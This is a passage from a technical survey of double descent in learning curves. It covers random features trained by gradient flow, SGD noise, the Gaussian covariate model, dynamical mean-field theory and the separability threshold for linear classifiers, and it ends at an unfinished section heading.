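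In the two-rate example, multiplying the slow group's step size by about 2,200 would make both groups reach their minima near t = 1.1. The excess risk there would be 0.33 + 0.09 = 0.42, while the lowest value with equal step sizes is 0.59. The final risk is still 0.60, so the new step sizes help only if the learner also stops early.

The ideal step sizes depend on the noise level and on the signal in each feature, which are usually unknown. Heckel and Yilmaz therefore suggest tuning them by trial, as practitioners do with other training settings.

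### Tests on neural networks

None of these formulas covers a deep network. The closest theoretical result is a theorem by Heckel and Yilmaz for two-layer ReLU networks. It bounds the test error from above by a sum of terms, some falling and some rising, at rates that depend on both layers. Such a bound can have two descents even if the error does not. The theorem also requires the width to grow at least as the tenth power of the number of samples.

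In a simulation of such a network with noiseless labels, the error descended twice when both layers used the same step size and initial scale, but only once when the second layer used a much smaller step size. The linear sum formula cannot explain the rise between the two descents, because every contribution in it falls steadily when the labels have no noise.

Heckel and Yilmaz then trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The first was a five-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. At the start of training, the directions in which this network would learn fastest belonged mostly to its final layer. Reducing that layer's step size removed the double descent and lowered the best early-stopped error. In ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, reducing the step size in the later half of the layers also removed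 the double descent.

Pezeshki and colleagues compared their formula with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. They varied the weight decay and averaged the results over 50 runs. With little weight decay, the test error fell, rose and fell again. With an intermediate amount it followed a U-shaped curve, and with a large amount the network did not overfit. Their formula gives the same sequence because weight decay adds to the penalty 1/t, which has a similar effect to stopping training earlier. Slow features require large weights, which weight decay suppresses. The comparison is qualitative because the formula predicts squared error for a linear model, while the experiment measured the share of misclassified images.

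Stephenson and Lee tested their two critical noise levels on ResNet-18 networks of several widths, again with CIFAR-10. With less than 2.5% label noise, they saw no double descent at any width. At the standard width, error was lower after the second descent with 2.5% to 5% noise, but lower at the first minimum with 10% noise. The narrowest networks showed little or no double descent. The phases appeared in the same order as in the linear model, but the noise percentages were measured rather than predicted by the model. The linear model also implies that double descent should disappear in sufficiently large networks, but they did not observe this disappearance.

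They also tried two ways of removing the second descent. One deleted fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 principal components with the largest variance, which account for 90% of the variance. The double descent disappeared, but test error increased because the deleted components contained useful information. This supports the idea that slow, informative features cause the second descent, although it doesn't identify those features inside the network.

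The other remedy was to interrupt training at different times and replace the final layer's weights with estimates of their fully trained values, calculated from an approximate formula. This removed the double descent at every noise level tested, from 0 to 40%, and gave a lower test error than standard training when the labels were noisy.

The two groups' explanations of their remedies conflict over which layers learn slowly. Heckel and Yilmaz attribute the double descent to final layers that learn too quickly, and remove it by slowing them down. Stephenson and Lee argue that the final layer is still learning late in training, and remove the double descent by moving that layer straight to its end point. Both sets of experiments suggest that differences in learning speed matter.

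*Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) points out that theories based on a single trained layer may miss causes of double descent that exist only in deeper models. It extends the analysis to linear networks with two trained layers, where the directions are no longer learned independently.

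## Random features followed through training time

In *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, Bodin and Macris (2021) calculated the test error of the random features model at every training time t, for any number of neurons and samples per input dimension. The model-wise, sample-wise and epoch-wise curves therefore all come from one solution. We can also calculate the error at every training time for linear regression, but there changing the model size changes the problem. Random features let us change the width alone, but the formulas so far apply only after training has converged.

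### The error at time t

The setting is close to that of Mei and Montanari's end-of-training theorem, with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian first-layer weights Θ. The true weights β have squared length 1, and the label noise has variance σ². The features of the N neurons on the n samples form an n × N matrix Z. Bodin and Macris shift the activation so that its average is zero, and divide the network's output by √N. The second-layer weights a start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance r₀² instead of starting at zero.

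The training loss is the average squared error plus a ridge penalty (λ/N)‖a‖². With a suitable unit of time, gradient flow gives

da/dt = −(ZᵀZ/N + δI)a + ZᵀY/√N, where δ = λn/N

and Y contains the labels. As in linear regression, the equation is linear, and the weights along an eigenvector of ZᵀZ/N with eigenvalue s converge at rate s + δ.

Gaussian equivalence splits each feature into a linear part with coefficient μ₁ and a noise-like remainder with coefficient μ⋆. Through the linear parts, the network in effect gives the d inputs the weights w = μ₁Θᵀa/√(dN). In large systems, with the label noise excluded,

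excess risk at time t = ‖β − w(t)‖² + μ⋆²‖a(t)‖²/N.

The first term is the error in the linear rule, and the second is the variance of the remainders. Large starting weights increase both. At t = 0 the excess risk is 1 + (μ₁² + μ⋆²)r₀², which is 2.36 for the ReLU with r₀ = 2, compared with 1 for a network that always predicts zero.

In linear regression with equal variances, each eigenvector contributes its own parabola to the risk, and the contributions add up. In the random features model, the matrix Θ mixes the eigenvectors, so two directions with rates s and s′ also make a joint contribution, part of which decays as e^(−(s+s′)t). The calculation therefore needs the statistics of pairs of directions.

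### Separating time from the random matrices

The solution for a(t) contains functions of the matrix K = ZᵀZ/N, such as e^(−tK). Cauchy's integral formula turns any such function into an integral around a closed curve in the complex plane that encloses the eigenvalues of K:

f(K) = −(1/2πi) ∮ f(z)(K − zI)⁻¹ dz.

Time appears only in the ordinary function f(z), for example e^(−tz), and the random matrix appears only in the inverse. We can therefore calculate the random part once and use it for every t.

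The squared length of w contains a(t) twice, with Θ in between, so calculating it requires two integrals and a random function of two complex numbers, x and y. This function is needed only at the single point x = y = −δ for the end of training, but at every pair of points on the curves for the full time course, which makes that calculation much longer.

### From a block matrix to ten equations

Gaussian equivalence replaces Z by μ₁XΘᵀ/√d + μ⋆Ω, where Ω is an independent Gaussian matrix. The random part then consists of traces of products and inverses of Gaussian matrices. Bodin and Macris calculate these traces with a linear pencil, a large block matrix in which each block is either a single Gaussian matrix or a multiple of the identity. They choose the blocks so that the pencil's inverse contains the products they need.

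The Marchenko–Pastur law provides a small example. Let A = X/√n, where X holds n samples of p independent features and γ = p/n. Build a matrix with −zI and −Aᵀ in its first row of blocks, and A and I in its second. Each block is at most linear in A, but the top-left block of the inverse is (AᵀA − zI)⁻¹. Let S be the average diagonal entry of that block and T the average diagonal entry of the bottom-right one. For large matrices they satisfy

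S = 1/(T − z) and T = 1/(1 + γS).

Eliminating T gives γzS² + (z + γ − 1)S + 1 = 0, the quadratic equation behind the variance formula for least squares.

The pencil for random features has 13 × 13 blocks, and its inverse contains every trace in the training and test errors. The same kind of rule gives 169 equations for the averages of the blocks. Many of the averages vanish, which leaves 39 equations, and computer algebra reduces these to ten. Three involve only x, three are the same equations with y in place of x, and four involve both.

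The ten equations have no simple closed solution, so Bodin and Macris solve them numerically at many points and integrate the results over the learning rates. Most of their plots took less than twelve hours on a standard computer. The equations can have several solutions. To choose one, Bodin and Macris require certain quantities to have a positive imaginary part, or to be positive at the real points used for the end of training. These conditions left only one solution in all their calculations, but they do not prove that this always happens.

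### How the peaks form

The main plots use these settings, where λ is the penalty and σ² the noise variance:

| What varies, besides time | Fixed settings | Main observation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, N/d | n/d = 3, μ₁ = 0.5, μ⋆ = 0.3, r₀ = 2, σ² = 0.16, λ = 0.001 | a dip, then a peak at N = n; two plateaus in very wide models |
| Samples, n/d | N/d = 2, μ₁ = 0.9, μ⋆ = 0.1, r₀ = 1, σ² = 0.64, λ = 0.0001 | the peak at n = d appears before the one at n = N |
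| Penalty, λ | N/d = 6, n/d = 3, μ₁ = 0.5, μ⋆ = 0.3, r₀ = 2, σ² = 0.25 | a long hump in time when λ is small |

In the first case, the coefficients are those of the ReLU. The peak at N = n is clear at t = 10¹⁰, long after training has converged. Stopping all the models between about t = 1 and t = 10 gives a much lower error near N = n than training to convergence. Stopping this early keeps out most of the noise in the slow directions, as in linear regression at p = n. The peak in model size therefore depends on how long the models have trained.

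The second case has two peaks as the number of samples varies, both of which already appear in the end-of-training formulas. Bodin and Macris find that the peak at n = d appears first, which is consistent with a bound on the learning rates. For N > n, the noise-like remainders keep the eigenvalues of all directions covered by the data above μ⋆²(1 − √(n/N))², up to corrections that vanish in large systems. This bound is about 0.0009 at n = d, so the peak there is complete after a few thousand units of time. At n = N the bound is zero, and only the penalty keeps the rates above 0.0001, so that peak can keep growing for about ten times as long.

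With a larger penalty, λ = 0.1, and r₀ = 0, the test error no longer shows double descent over the number of neurons.

### Two plateaus in wide models

In models with many more neurons than samples, the test error falls to a plateau, stays there for a long time and then falls to a lower one. The training error stabilises long before the second fall. Bodin and Macris compare this to grokking, in which a network fits its training data and then, much later, suddenly starts to predict new data well, but they note that the resemblance is only partial.

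The second fall comes from the starting weights. As in linear regression, the data leave them unchanged in N − n directions when N exceeds n, so only the penalty shrinks them there, by a factor e^(−δt). If we apply the earlier formula for unequal variances to the Gaussian-equivalent features, these leftover starting weights initially add

r₀²μ₁²(n/d)(1/κ − 1)(1 − n/N)

to the excess risk, where κ is again the fraction of each true weight that an infinitely wide model recovers. For the ReLU with n = 3d, κ is 0.86. With r₀ = 2, σ² = 0.16 and a very small penalty, this gives the following excess risks:

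| N/n | At the start | First plateau | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.36 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| no limit | 2.36 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

On the first plateau, the widest model is hardly better than one with twice as many neurons as samples. Most of the advantage of width appears only after the penalty has removed the starting weights. Their contribution shrinks as e^(−2δt), so the second fall happens around t = 1/δ = N/(λn). With ten neurons per sample and λ = 0.001, that is t = 10,000, whereas the directions covered by the data have essentially converged by t = 100.

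Two further plots are consistent with this explanation. In one, the second plateau seems to disappear when r₀ = 0. In the other, Bodin and Macris hold δ fixed instead of λ, and the timing no longer depends on the width in overparameterised models.

They also report that the structures in time are more marked for the steep activation tanh(5x) than for tanh(x), and connect this to the slope. But the plot for tanh(5x) uses r₀ = 2 and the one for tanh(x) uses r₀ = 0, so the starting weights alone could account for much of the difference.

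### A second descent in time

The third case has N = 2n, with larger label noise and large starting weights. For small penalties, the test error falls, rises to a low hump and falls again, which is epoch-wise double descent. The hump is wide on a logarithmic time axis, and Bodin and Macris describe the wait for the second descent as exponentially longer.

The second descent has the same cause as the second fall in wide models. In the directions covered by the data, the weights converge at rates of at least 0.008, so they have settled after several hundred units of time. The excess risk is then 0.76, of which 0.25 comes from the leftover starting weights. This part shrinks as e^(−λt) when N = 2n, which lowers the excess risk to 0.50. With λ = 0.0001, the 0.25 falls to 37% of its value by t = 10,000. The time required is proportional to 1/λ, so the second descent does not occur without a penalty.

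The late stage only removes an error that was present before training began, so it does not help a learner that starts from zero weights. In the linear models with two learning rates, by contrast, the late stage adds signal.

Bodin and Macris say their hump is very reminiscent of the one that Nakkiran and colleagues measured in deep networks. The shapes are similar, but the calculation doesn't show that the two humps have the same cause. One could test this by varying the starting weights and the weight decay λ in a deep network and checking whether the time of the second descent scales as 1/λ.

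### Assumptions and later proofs

Parts of the solution that Bodin and Macris call exact rest on assumptions. The contour integrals hold for any finite network. To reach the large-size limit, they assume that the random functions in the integrals concentrate, meaning they converge to fixed values as the system grows. They also assume that the limiting functions are smooth away from the eigenvalues and that Gaussian equivalence applies to them.

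Given these assumptions, they conjecture that the errors of real networks converge to the calculated ones at every time. They also conjecture that the limits of large size and long time can be taken in either order. This second conjecture is less worrying with a positive penalty. The distance of the weights from their final value then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−δt) at every size, so exchanging the limits should be valid as long as ‖a‖²/N stays bounded. Without a penalty, this argument fails because the slowest rate at N = n goes to zero as the system grows.

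The rule that turns a linear pencil into equations has a rigorous proof in random matrix theory, but for a less general class of pencils than Bodin and Macris need. They derive their version with the replica method.

Simulations support the result. At the end of training, the formulas match least-squares fits with 5,000 inputs, averaged over ten runs. Other simulations tested the theory over the whole time course, using ten training runs at 200 and at 1,000 inputs, with 1.4 samples and 1.8 neurons per input and no label noise. Further runs with 100 inputs reproduced the late stages up to t = 10⁶. These checks cover a few settings and make an error in the formulas unlikely, but they do not prove the conjectures.

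Later work has strengthened some of the steps. Bodin and Macris (2022), in *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model*, rederived the solution more simply but still assumed concentration. *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023) develops a theory for pencils with correlated entries and uses it to find the test error of random features with a ridge penalty at the end of training, under only mild boundedness conditions on the data. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) treats the two-variable functions needed for the time course, for random features without a nonlinear activation.

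Bodin and Macris left open how their method compares with dynamical mean-field theory, a physics technique that describes a large system through correlations between its states at different times. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) applies that theory to a simple random features model under gradient flow. It splits the training equation into four steps, each linear in one random matrix, much as a linear pencil does. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) also follows a random features network trained by gradient flow in the large-size limit, but for diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise.

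### Stochastic gradient descent with repeated passes

Practitioners rarely use the full gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each sample or small batch, which adds randomness to the training path. In *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022) proved how this randomness changes the error for a broad class of least-squares problems with a ridge penalty. Their applications include random features with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian first-layer weights, in the proportional limit.

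They consider single-sample updates that draw from the same n samples again and again, with one unit of time for every n updates. Their formula has the form

test error of SGD at time t = test error of gradient flow + accumulated sampling noise.

The noise added at an earlier time s is proportional to the training error at s and to the square of the step size, and later training partly removes it. The training error satisfies an equation of the same form, known as a Volterra equation, which can be solved step by step. For any fixed length of training, the probability that SGD deviates noticeably from the formula shrinks faster than any inverse power of the dimension.

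At the end of training with a constant step size, the remaining SGD noise is proportional to the training error that gradient flow would leave. That training error is almost zero for an overparameterised model with a tiny penalty, so SGD ends with nearly the same test error as gradient flow. Below the interpolation threshold, SGD noise still adds to the test error unless the step size goes to zero slowly enough for training to finish.

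The theorem takes the actual feature matrix as given, so it proves that the random order of the samples averages out, but not the limiting equations of Bodin and Macris, which also average over the data and the first-layer weights. In a test with 4,000 handwritten-digit images and 2,000 ReLU features, Paquette and colleagues found that the formula matched the training and test errors of a single run. *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (2022) gives exact risk curves for SGD, both with repeated passes and with a stream of new samples, and includes random features as an application.

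### A single pass through the data

*On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD* (Liu, Suykens and Cevher, 2021) studies SGD that uses each sample once and returns the average of the weights over training. The step size at update t is proportional to t^(−c), with 0 ≤ c < 1, so c = 0 gives a constant step size. The analysis allows non-Gaussian inputs and any activation function with bounded slope.

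They prove upper bounds on the bias and the variance instead of calculating the error. Up to constant factors,

bias ≤ n^(c−1),

variance ≤ Nn^(c−1) for N ≤ n, and 1 + n^(c−1) + n/N for N > n.

The variance bound rises with the number of neurons N until N = n, then falls. Liu and colleagues interpret this, together with the decreasing bias bound, as double descent, but the bias bound decreases with the number of samples and does not depend on N.

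The variance bound doesn't establish where the true error peaks, or whether it peaks at all. With n = 600 and c = 0.5, the bound falls from 24.5 at N = 600 to 2.04 at N = 601, but the error of a real network is unlikely to drop so sharply. With constant steps, the bound at N = n stays finite however large n is, while the error of the minimum-norm interpolator diverges there. This agrees with the finding that the peak at N = n requires long training, since one pass gives the slow directions little time to pick up noise.

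Liu and colleagues trained on 600 images of the digits 3 and 7. Each random vector supplied two features, so the threshold was at 300 random vectors. The errors of SGD and the minimum-norm solution both peaked there. But the team started SGD close to the minimum-norm solution, with Gaussian noise added, because a single pass is short. The peak in SGD's error may therefore come from its starting point, so the experiment is weak evidence that one pass from small weights would produce a peak.

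## The Gaussian covariate model: one formula for many settings

Least squares, missing features, unequal variances and random features, which had separate calculations in the earlier sections, are all special cases of the Gaussian covariate model. In this model, the target and the learner each take a different linear transformation of the same Gaussian vector as input. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* and proved a formula for the error at the end of training. In 2022, Bodin and Macris calculated the error at every earlier time for gradient flow on the squared loss.

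### Two views of one vector

Each example starts from a vector z of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d. The target sees Bᵀz and computes the label βᵀBᵀz. The learner sees Aᵀz and predicts bᵀAᵀz, where b contains the trained weights. The matrices A and B can stretch, mix or delete the coordinates of z, which is enough to build all of these models:

| Setting | What the target sees (B) | What the learner sees (A) |
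|---|---|---|
| Least squares with noisy labels | the inputs and some noise coordinates | the inputs |
| Missing features | the inputs and some noise coordinates | some of the inputs |
| Unequal variances | all coordinates at the same scale | the same coordinates at different scales |
| Random features | the inputs and some noise coordinates | random mixtures of the inputs, each with its own extra noise |
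| Kernel regression | the kernel's features | the kernel's features |

Label noise needs no separate term, because it consists of coordinates that B includes in the target and A omits from the learner's input. The test error in this section therefore includes the noise variance σ².

For random features, the matrix A is random, so the calculation must also average over the first-layer weights. Bodin and Macris average over the data first and these weights second. Their largest linear pencil then has 6 × 6 blocks, compared with 13 × 13 in their 2021 solution of the same model.

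### The error at the end of training

The learner minimises the squared error summed over n samples, plus λ‖b‖². Let φ = n/d be the number of samples per direction of z (φ no longer stands for the activation function). The eigenvalues u₁, …, u_d of AAᵀ measure how strongly each direction contributes to the learner's inputs, and c_i is the weight of direction i in the labels. The variance of the labels is the average of c_i² over the d directions.

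Training leaves a fraction ℓ_i of the weight along direction i unlearned. These fractions depend on a single number ζ:

ℓ_i = ζ/(φu_i + ζ), where ζ = λ + average of u_iℓ_i.

The second equation is self-consistent, since ζ appears on both sides. It shows that ζ is an effective ridge penalty, made up of the actual penalty and the input variance that the learner has not managed to use. The limiting test error is

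test error = (average of c_i²ℓ_i²) / (1 − (1/φ) × average of (1 − ℓ_i)²).

The numerator is the part of the target that the learner misses. The denominator lies between 0 and 1, so dividing by it magnifies this error. The magnification occurs because the weights are fitted to a finite sample, in which the missed part of the target acts as noise.

The denominator also determines where peaks can occur. As in the earlier formula for unequal variances, the learned fractions 1 − ℓ_i sum to n if there is no penalty and the learner has more directions than samples. Their squares also sum to n, which makes the denominator zero, only if every fraction is either 0 or 1. A peak therefore appears when there are just enough samples to learn some directions completely and the others not at all, unless the numerator is also zero.

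At the end of training, the training error without the penalty term is (λ/ζ)² times the test error. Because 1/ζ is the average of 1/(s + λ) over the n eigenvalues s of the matrix of inner products between training inputs, a learner can calculate ζ and estimate the test error from the training data alone. Bodin and Macris point out that this simple ratio does not hold earlier in training.

### Recovering equal-variance least squares

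As a check, suppose the learner sees p inputs of equal variance, the labels carry a signal of variance r² and noise of variance σ², and λ goes to zero. All p inputs have the same learned fraction. If p is larger than n, the fractions must add up to n, so each is n/p. The noise directions remain entirely unlearned, and the formula gives

test error = [r²(1 − n/p)² + σ²] / (1 − n/p) = r²(1 − n/p) + σ²/(1 − n/p).

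If p is smaller than n, the fractions cannot add up to n, so the other solution, ζ = 0, applies. The learner then learns every input completely, and the test error is σ²/(1 − p/n). Subtracting σ² from both expressions gives the excess risk formulas that Hastie and colleagues proved.

### The error during training

To follow training, we allow the penalty in the equation for ζ to be a complex number −x. This gives functions ζ(x) and ℓ_i(x) in place of single numbers. The test-error formula becomes a function of two such numbers:

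F(x, y) = (average of c_i²ℓ_i(x)ℓ_i(y)) / (1 − (1/φ) × average of (1 − ℓ_i(x))(1 − ℓ_i(y))).

For zero starting weights and λ = 0, the result of Bodin and Macris simplifies to

test error at time t = −(1/4π²) ∮∮ e^(−t(x+y)) F(x, y)/(xy) dx dy,

where both curves enclose zero and all the eigenvalues of the training inputs. As in their random-feature solution, time enters only through the exponential. As t grows, the contributions of the positive eigenvalues die out, and only the value at x = y = 0 remains. This value is F(0, 0), the end-of-training error.

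The general formula also allows a ridge penalty and random starting weights, which add a separate, decaying term.

### Three groups of directions

The formula makes it easy to construct curves with several peaks. Bodin and Macris divide the directions of z into equal groups and give each group a very different scale in the learner's input. With three groups, the values of u_i are 1, 1/α and 1/α², where α is large. All directions contribute equally to the labels, which have variance 1 and no noise. As α goes to infinity and λ to zero, the test errors are as follows.

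| φ = n/d | Learned fraction: strong, middle, weak group | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 6.7 |
| 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 | no finite limit |
| 0.34 | 1, 0.02, 0 | 34 |
| 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 0 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 1, 1, 0 | no finite limit |
| 5/6 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Learning proceeds one group at a time, and the groups not yet reached act as label noise. At φ = 1/6, the learner has half as many samples as there are strong directions, so γ = 2 for the strong group. This group's signal has variance 1/3, and the two weaker groups act as noise of variance 2/3. The equal-variance formula, with the noise included, gives 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 2 = 1.5, as in the table.

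At φ = 1/2, fitting the strong group takes d/3 of the d/2 samples. The remaining d/6 samples are again half the number of directions in the next group, and only the weak group acts as noise. The same formula gives an error of 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 0.83. But the learner must also fit the strong group's weights despite this error. The strong group has two-thirds as many weights as there are samples, which multiplies the error by 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 and gives 2.5.

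With all three groups included, the learner does worse than always predicting zero until φ exceeds about 0.82. There is no peak at φ = 1, because no unlearned group remains to act as noise.

The two peaks become infinite only as α → ∞, and for finite α their height is roughly √α/3. At φ = 1/3, the full equation gives heights of about 3.7 for α = 100 and 34 for α = 10,000. The extra peak that Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob found for pooled data grows in the same way.

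Mel and Ganguli (2021), in *A Theory of High Dimensional Regression with Arbitrary Correlations*, also found multiple descents in ridge regression. They traced these descents to a series of phase transitions that occur as the amount of data grows and affect both the error and the best penalty.

### Clusters of eigenvalues and ripples in time

The peaks are also visible in the eigenvalues of the training inputs. Below φ = 1/3, the nonzero eigenvalues form one cluster, which comes from the strong group. Once there are more samples than strong directions, a second cluster appears at a scale about α times smaller, and a third appears after φ = 2/3. Just before a new cluster separates, some eigenvalues in the cluster above it are very small and magnify the noise from the unlearned groups, just as the small eigenvalues at p = n magnify label noise.

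Each eigenvalue sets how fast its direction is learned, so separate clusters of eigenvalues divide training into stages. Suppose φ = 1 and α is very large. The test error starts at 1. After the first stage, the learner has fitted only the strong group, with one-third as many weights as samples. The other two groups act as noise of variance 2/3, so the error is (2/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1. After the second stage, it has fitted two groups, and the error is still (1/3)/(1 − 2/3) = 1. The error falls to zero in the third stage.

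Between these plateaus the error dips, because early in each stage the learner fits more signal than noise. If we use the best ridge penalty as a stand-in for the best stopping time, the dips reach about 0.82 near t = 1 and 0.71 near t = α. The error therefore falls three times during training. Bodin and Macris plotted the case α = 100 with a small penalty, where the stages are less cleanly separated, and saw "ripples" in both the test and the training error. Their plot over φ and time shows the peaks at 1/3 and 2/3 forming one after the other, with the second complete only after about t = 10,000.

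The test error rises here even though the labels contain no noise. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* describes a general reason for such rises. If Z is the n × d matrix of the vectors z, the gap e between the learner's rule and the true one satisfies

de/dt = −AAᵀZᵀZe.

The matrix AAᵀZᵀZ is symmetric when the learner's features have the same scale in every direction, and the length of e then never grows. If the scales differ, the matrix is generally not symmetric, and e can grow for a while before it shrinks.

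Kernel regression with many inputs produces separated scales without special design, because common kernels have eigenvalues of order 1/Dᵏ for polynomials of degree k in D inputs. As the number of samples grows, it therefore learns polynomials of one degree after another, as the infinitely wide random features model does. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* adds training time and calculates the error when both the number of samples and the time are of order Dᵏ. Within such a stage, the error can rise and fall with more samples and also with longer training.

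### Handwritten digits

Bodin and Macris tested the formula on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The learner was a linear function of the pixels, and the labels were 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones.

Real images do not come with matrices A and B, but the formula doesn't need them separately. It needs only the covariance matrix of the learner's inputs, the covariance of each input with the label, and the variance of the labels. Bodin and Macris estimated these from the whole collection and trained on much smaller random samples. Loureiro and colleagues had proved that any linear rule that reproduces all the labels gives the same prediction, so nobody has to find the "true" rule.

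The first test compared theoretical and measured errors at the end of training for different sample sizes, with λ = 0.001 and 20 runs. The second compared them throughout gradient descent with 700 samples, close to the peak, using λ = 0.01, steps of 0.01 and ten runs. The curves agreed well in both tests, and in the second the high error near the peak built up during training.

Between 100 and 1,000 samples, the measured test error was slightly higher than predicted, and the gap was wider for smaller penalties. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the measured error was also slightly too high with fewer than 1,000 samples. With more samples, it matched the prediction well.

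The theory also fails when the training sample makes up a large part of the available data. Loureiro and colleagues show this with neural tangent kernel regression on 7,000 images of eights and nines. The formula predicts that the error falls to zero as the training sample grows to include all the images, because some rule reproduces every label. The real error levels off above zero because that rule makes some mistakes on new images.

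This tests whether the covariances determine the error curve, and for these tasks they nearly do. The covariances come from all 70,000 images, so this is not a forecast from the training sample alone.

### Why it works for linear learners and not for trained networks

The squared error of a linear learner depends on the data only through the covariances of the training sample and the full population. For large matrices, the relevant combinations of these covariances take almost the same values for many distributions as for Gaussian data. Loureiro and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation of why the Gaussian prediction matches the squared error on images, whose pixel values are far from Gaussian, but they do not prove it for images. When they kept the same fitted weights but counted misclassified digits instead, the prediction no longer matched, because the number of misclassifications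 depends on more than covariances.

The linear learner's inputs can come from a neural network, as long as the network stays fixed. Loureiro and colleagues trained a three-layer network on all of Fashion-MNIST and saved its hidden layers after 0, 5, 50 and 200 epochs. For each saved version, they refitted only the last layer on random subsets of the images, and the formula predicted the errors closely. The 2,352 hidden features initially varied in 2,352 independent directions, but in only 380 after 200 epochs. Training the hidden layers thus lowered the interpolation threshold of the last layer.

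These curves describe a new last layer on top of frozen features, not the network's own training, in which the features change too. During that training, A would vary with time and depend on the training sample, but every formula above requires A to be fixed and independent of the data. The hidden layers had also already learned from the test images, so the errors are a poor guide to how the network would perform on new images.

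### What remains unproved

The end-of-training formula is the best supported. Loureiro and colleagues proved it for Gaussian data and a positive penalty, and Bodin and Macris's formula reduces to it as t goes to infinity. The formula for earlier times is an exact calculation that depends on assumptions. Bodin and Macris assume concentration, as they did in 2021. They also assume that suitable curves around the eigenvalues exist and that the results remain valid when λ is zero.

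They also give a new derivation of the rule for linear pencils. It adds the random part of the matrix gradually, as a random walk in time, and tracks how the averages of the blocks in the inverse matrix change. This replaces the replica method of their 2021 paper but is also not rigorous, because it assumes that these averages converge and that a remaining error term vanishes.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

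Physicists have another method for following large systems through time. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) replaces the full set of weights by one representative weight. Suppose we add one feature to a least-squares problem with equal variances. Its weight slightly changes the errors on all n training samples, and those changes later act back on the weight. In a large system, this feedback has a predictable strength, and the other weights together act like Gaussian noise. The gap h between the new weight and its true value then satisfies

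dh/dt = g(t) − ∫₀ᵗ R(t, t′)h(t′) dt′,

where g is the Gaussian noise. The response function R measures how much a small disturbance at time t′ changes a training error at time t. The correlation function C(t, t′) is the average of h(t)h(t′), and C(t, t) is the excess risk, with the label noise excluded. A similar equation holds for the error on one training sample, and the two must be solved together because each determines the noise in the other.

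DMFT equations are generally nonlinear and involve all pairs of times, so researchers usually have to solve them numerically. Bodin and Macris need only algebraic equations and an integral, which they can evaluate directly for any training time.

For linear models trained by gradient flow, the DMFT equations reduce to the same algebraic ones. The response then depends only on the time difference t − t′, and *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* uses a Fourier transform to turn the integral into a product. For features with unequal variances, the transformed response at frequency ω satisfies

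R = 1 − (1/n) × sum over i of φu_iR/(iω + φu_iR),

where the i multiplying ω is the imaginary unit. Setting R = iω/ζ(x) and x = −iω turns this into the equation for ζ(x). The transformed correlation function has the same denominator as F(x, y). *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* likewise recovers results from both DMFT and random matrix theory.

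DMFT applies more widely because it does not require the training equation to be linear. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) applies it to networks in which each effective weight is a product of trained parameters. DMFT is also more rigorous in some settings. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) proves its equations for a broad class of supervised learning problems, including training with momentum.

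In special cases, the DMFT equations have a simple solution even with stochastic gradients. One example in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) is a linear regression without the memory term. With zero starting weights, a signal of variance r² and gradient noise of strength τ below 2, its equations give

test error at time t = E∞ + (r² + σ² − E∞)e^(−(2−τ)t), where E∞ = 2σ²/(2 − τ).

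This error moves steadily from its starting value to its final one, so the example has no epoch-wise double descent.

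## Classification and networks whose features are trained

The exact curves so far assume squared loss and features that stay fixed during training. Most neural networks are classifiers that use a different loss and learn their features. Exact curves for the end of training still exist when only the loss changes, but when the features are also trained, exact results exist only in special cases.

### When two classes become separable

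Suppose each label y is +1 or −1 and a linear classifier predicts the sign of x·b. The test error is now the share of new examples that it misclassifies, including mistakes that no classifier could avoid. This error can't diverge because it is at most 1, and random guessing gives an error of 1/2.

The usual training loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(x·b) is the example's margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. If some b gives every training example a positive margin, the data are linearly separable, and scaling b up drives the loss toward zero. Otherwise, the loss cannot approach zero. The interpolation threshold for logistic loss is therefore the model size at which the data become separable, not p = n.

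Separating n examples takes fewer parameters than fitting n numbers exactly, because each example restricts b to a plane in regression but only to one side of a plane in classification. For purely random labels, Cover showed in 1965 that the threshold is at p = n/2. The threshold is lower if the labels follow a rule that the learner can represent, because the rule already classifies many examples correctly and fewer parameters can correct the rest.

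Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, calculated how much lower. In one of their two models, the classes are Gaussian clouds with variance one in every direction, centred at β and −β. The learner sees p of the features, and c is the length of the part of β that belongs to them. In the proportional limit, the threshold is where

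p/n = minimum over ρ of [average of (−ρc − G)₊²] / (1 − ρ²).

Here G is a standard Gaussian variable, (x)₊ is the larger of x and 0, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between b and the visible part of β. For c = 0 the minimum is Cover's ½. It falls to 0.27 for c = 1 and to 0.048 for c = 2, so 1,000 samples become separable with about 500, 270 and 48 features respectively. The second model, in which the probability of each label is a logistic function of the inputs, has a similar formula.

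### Why gradient descent approaches the maximum margin

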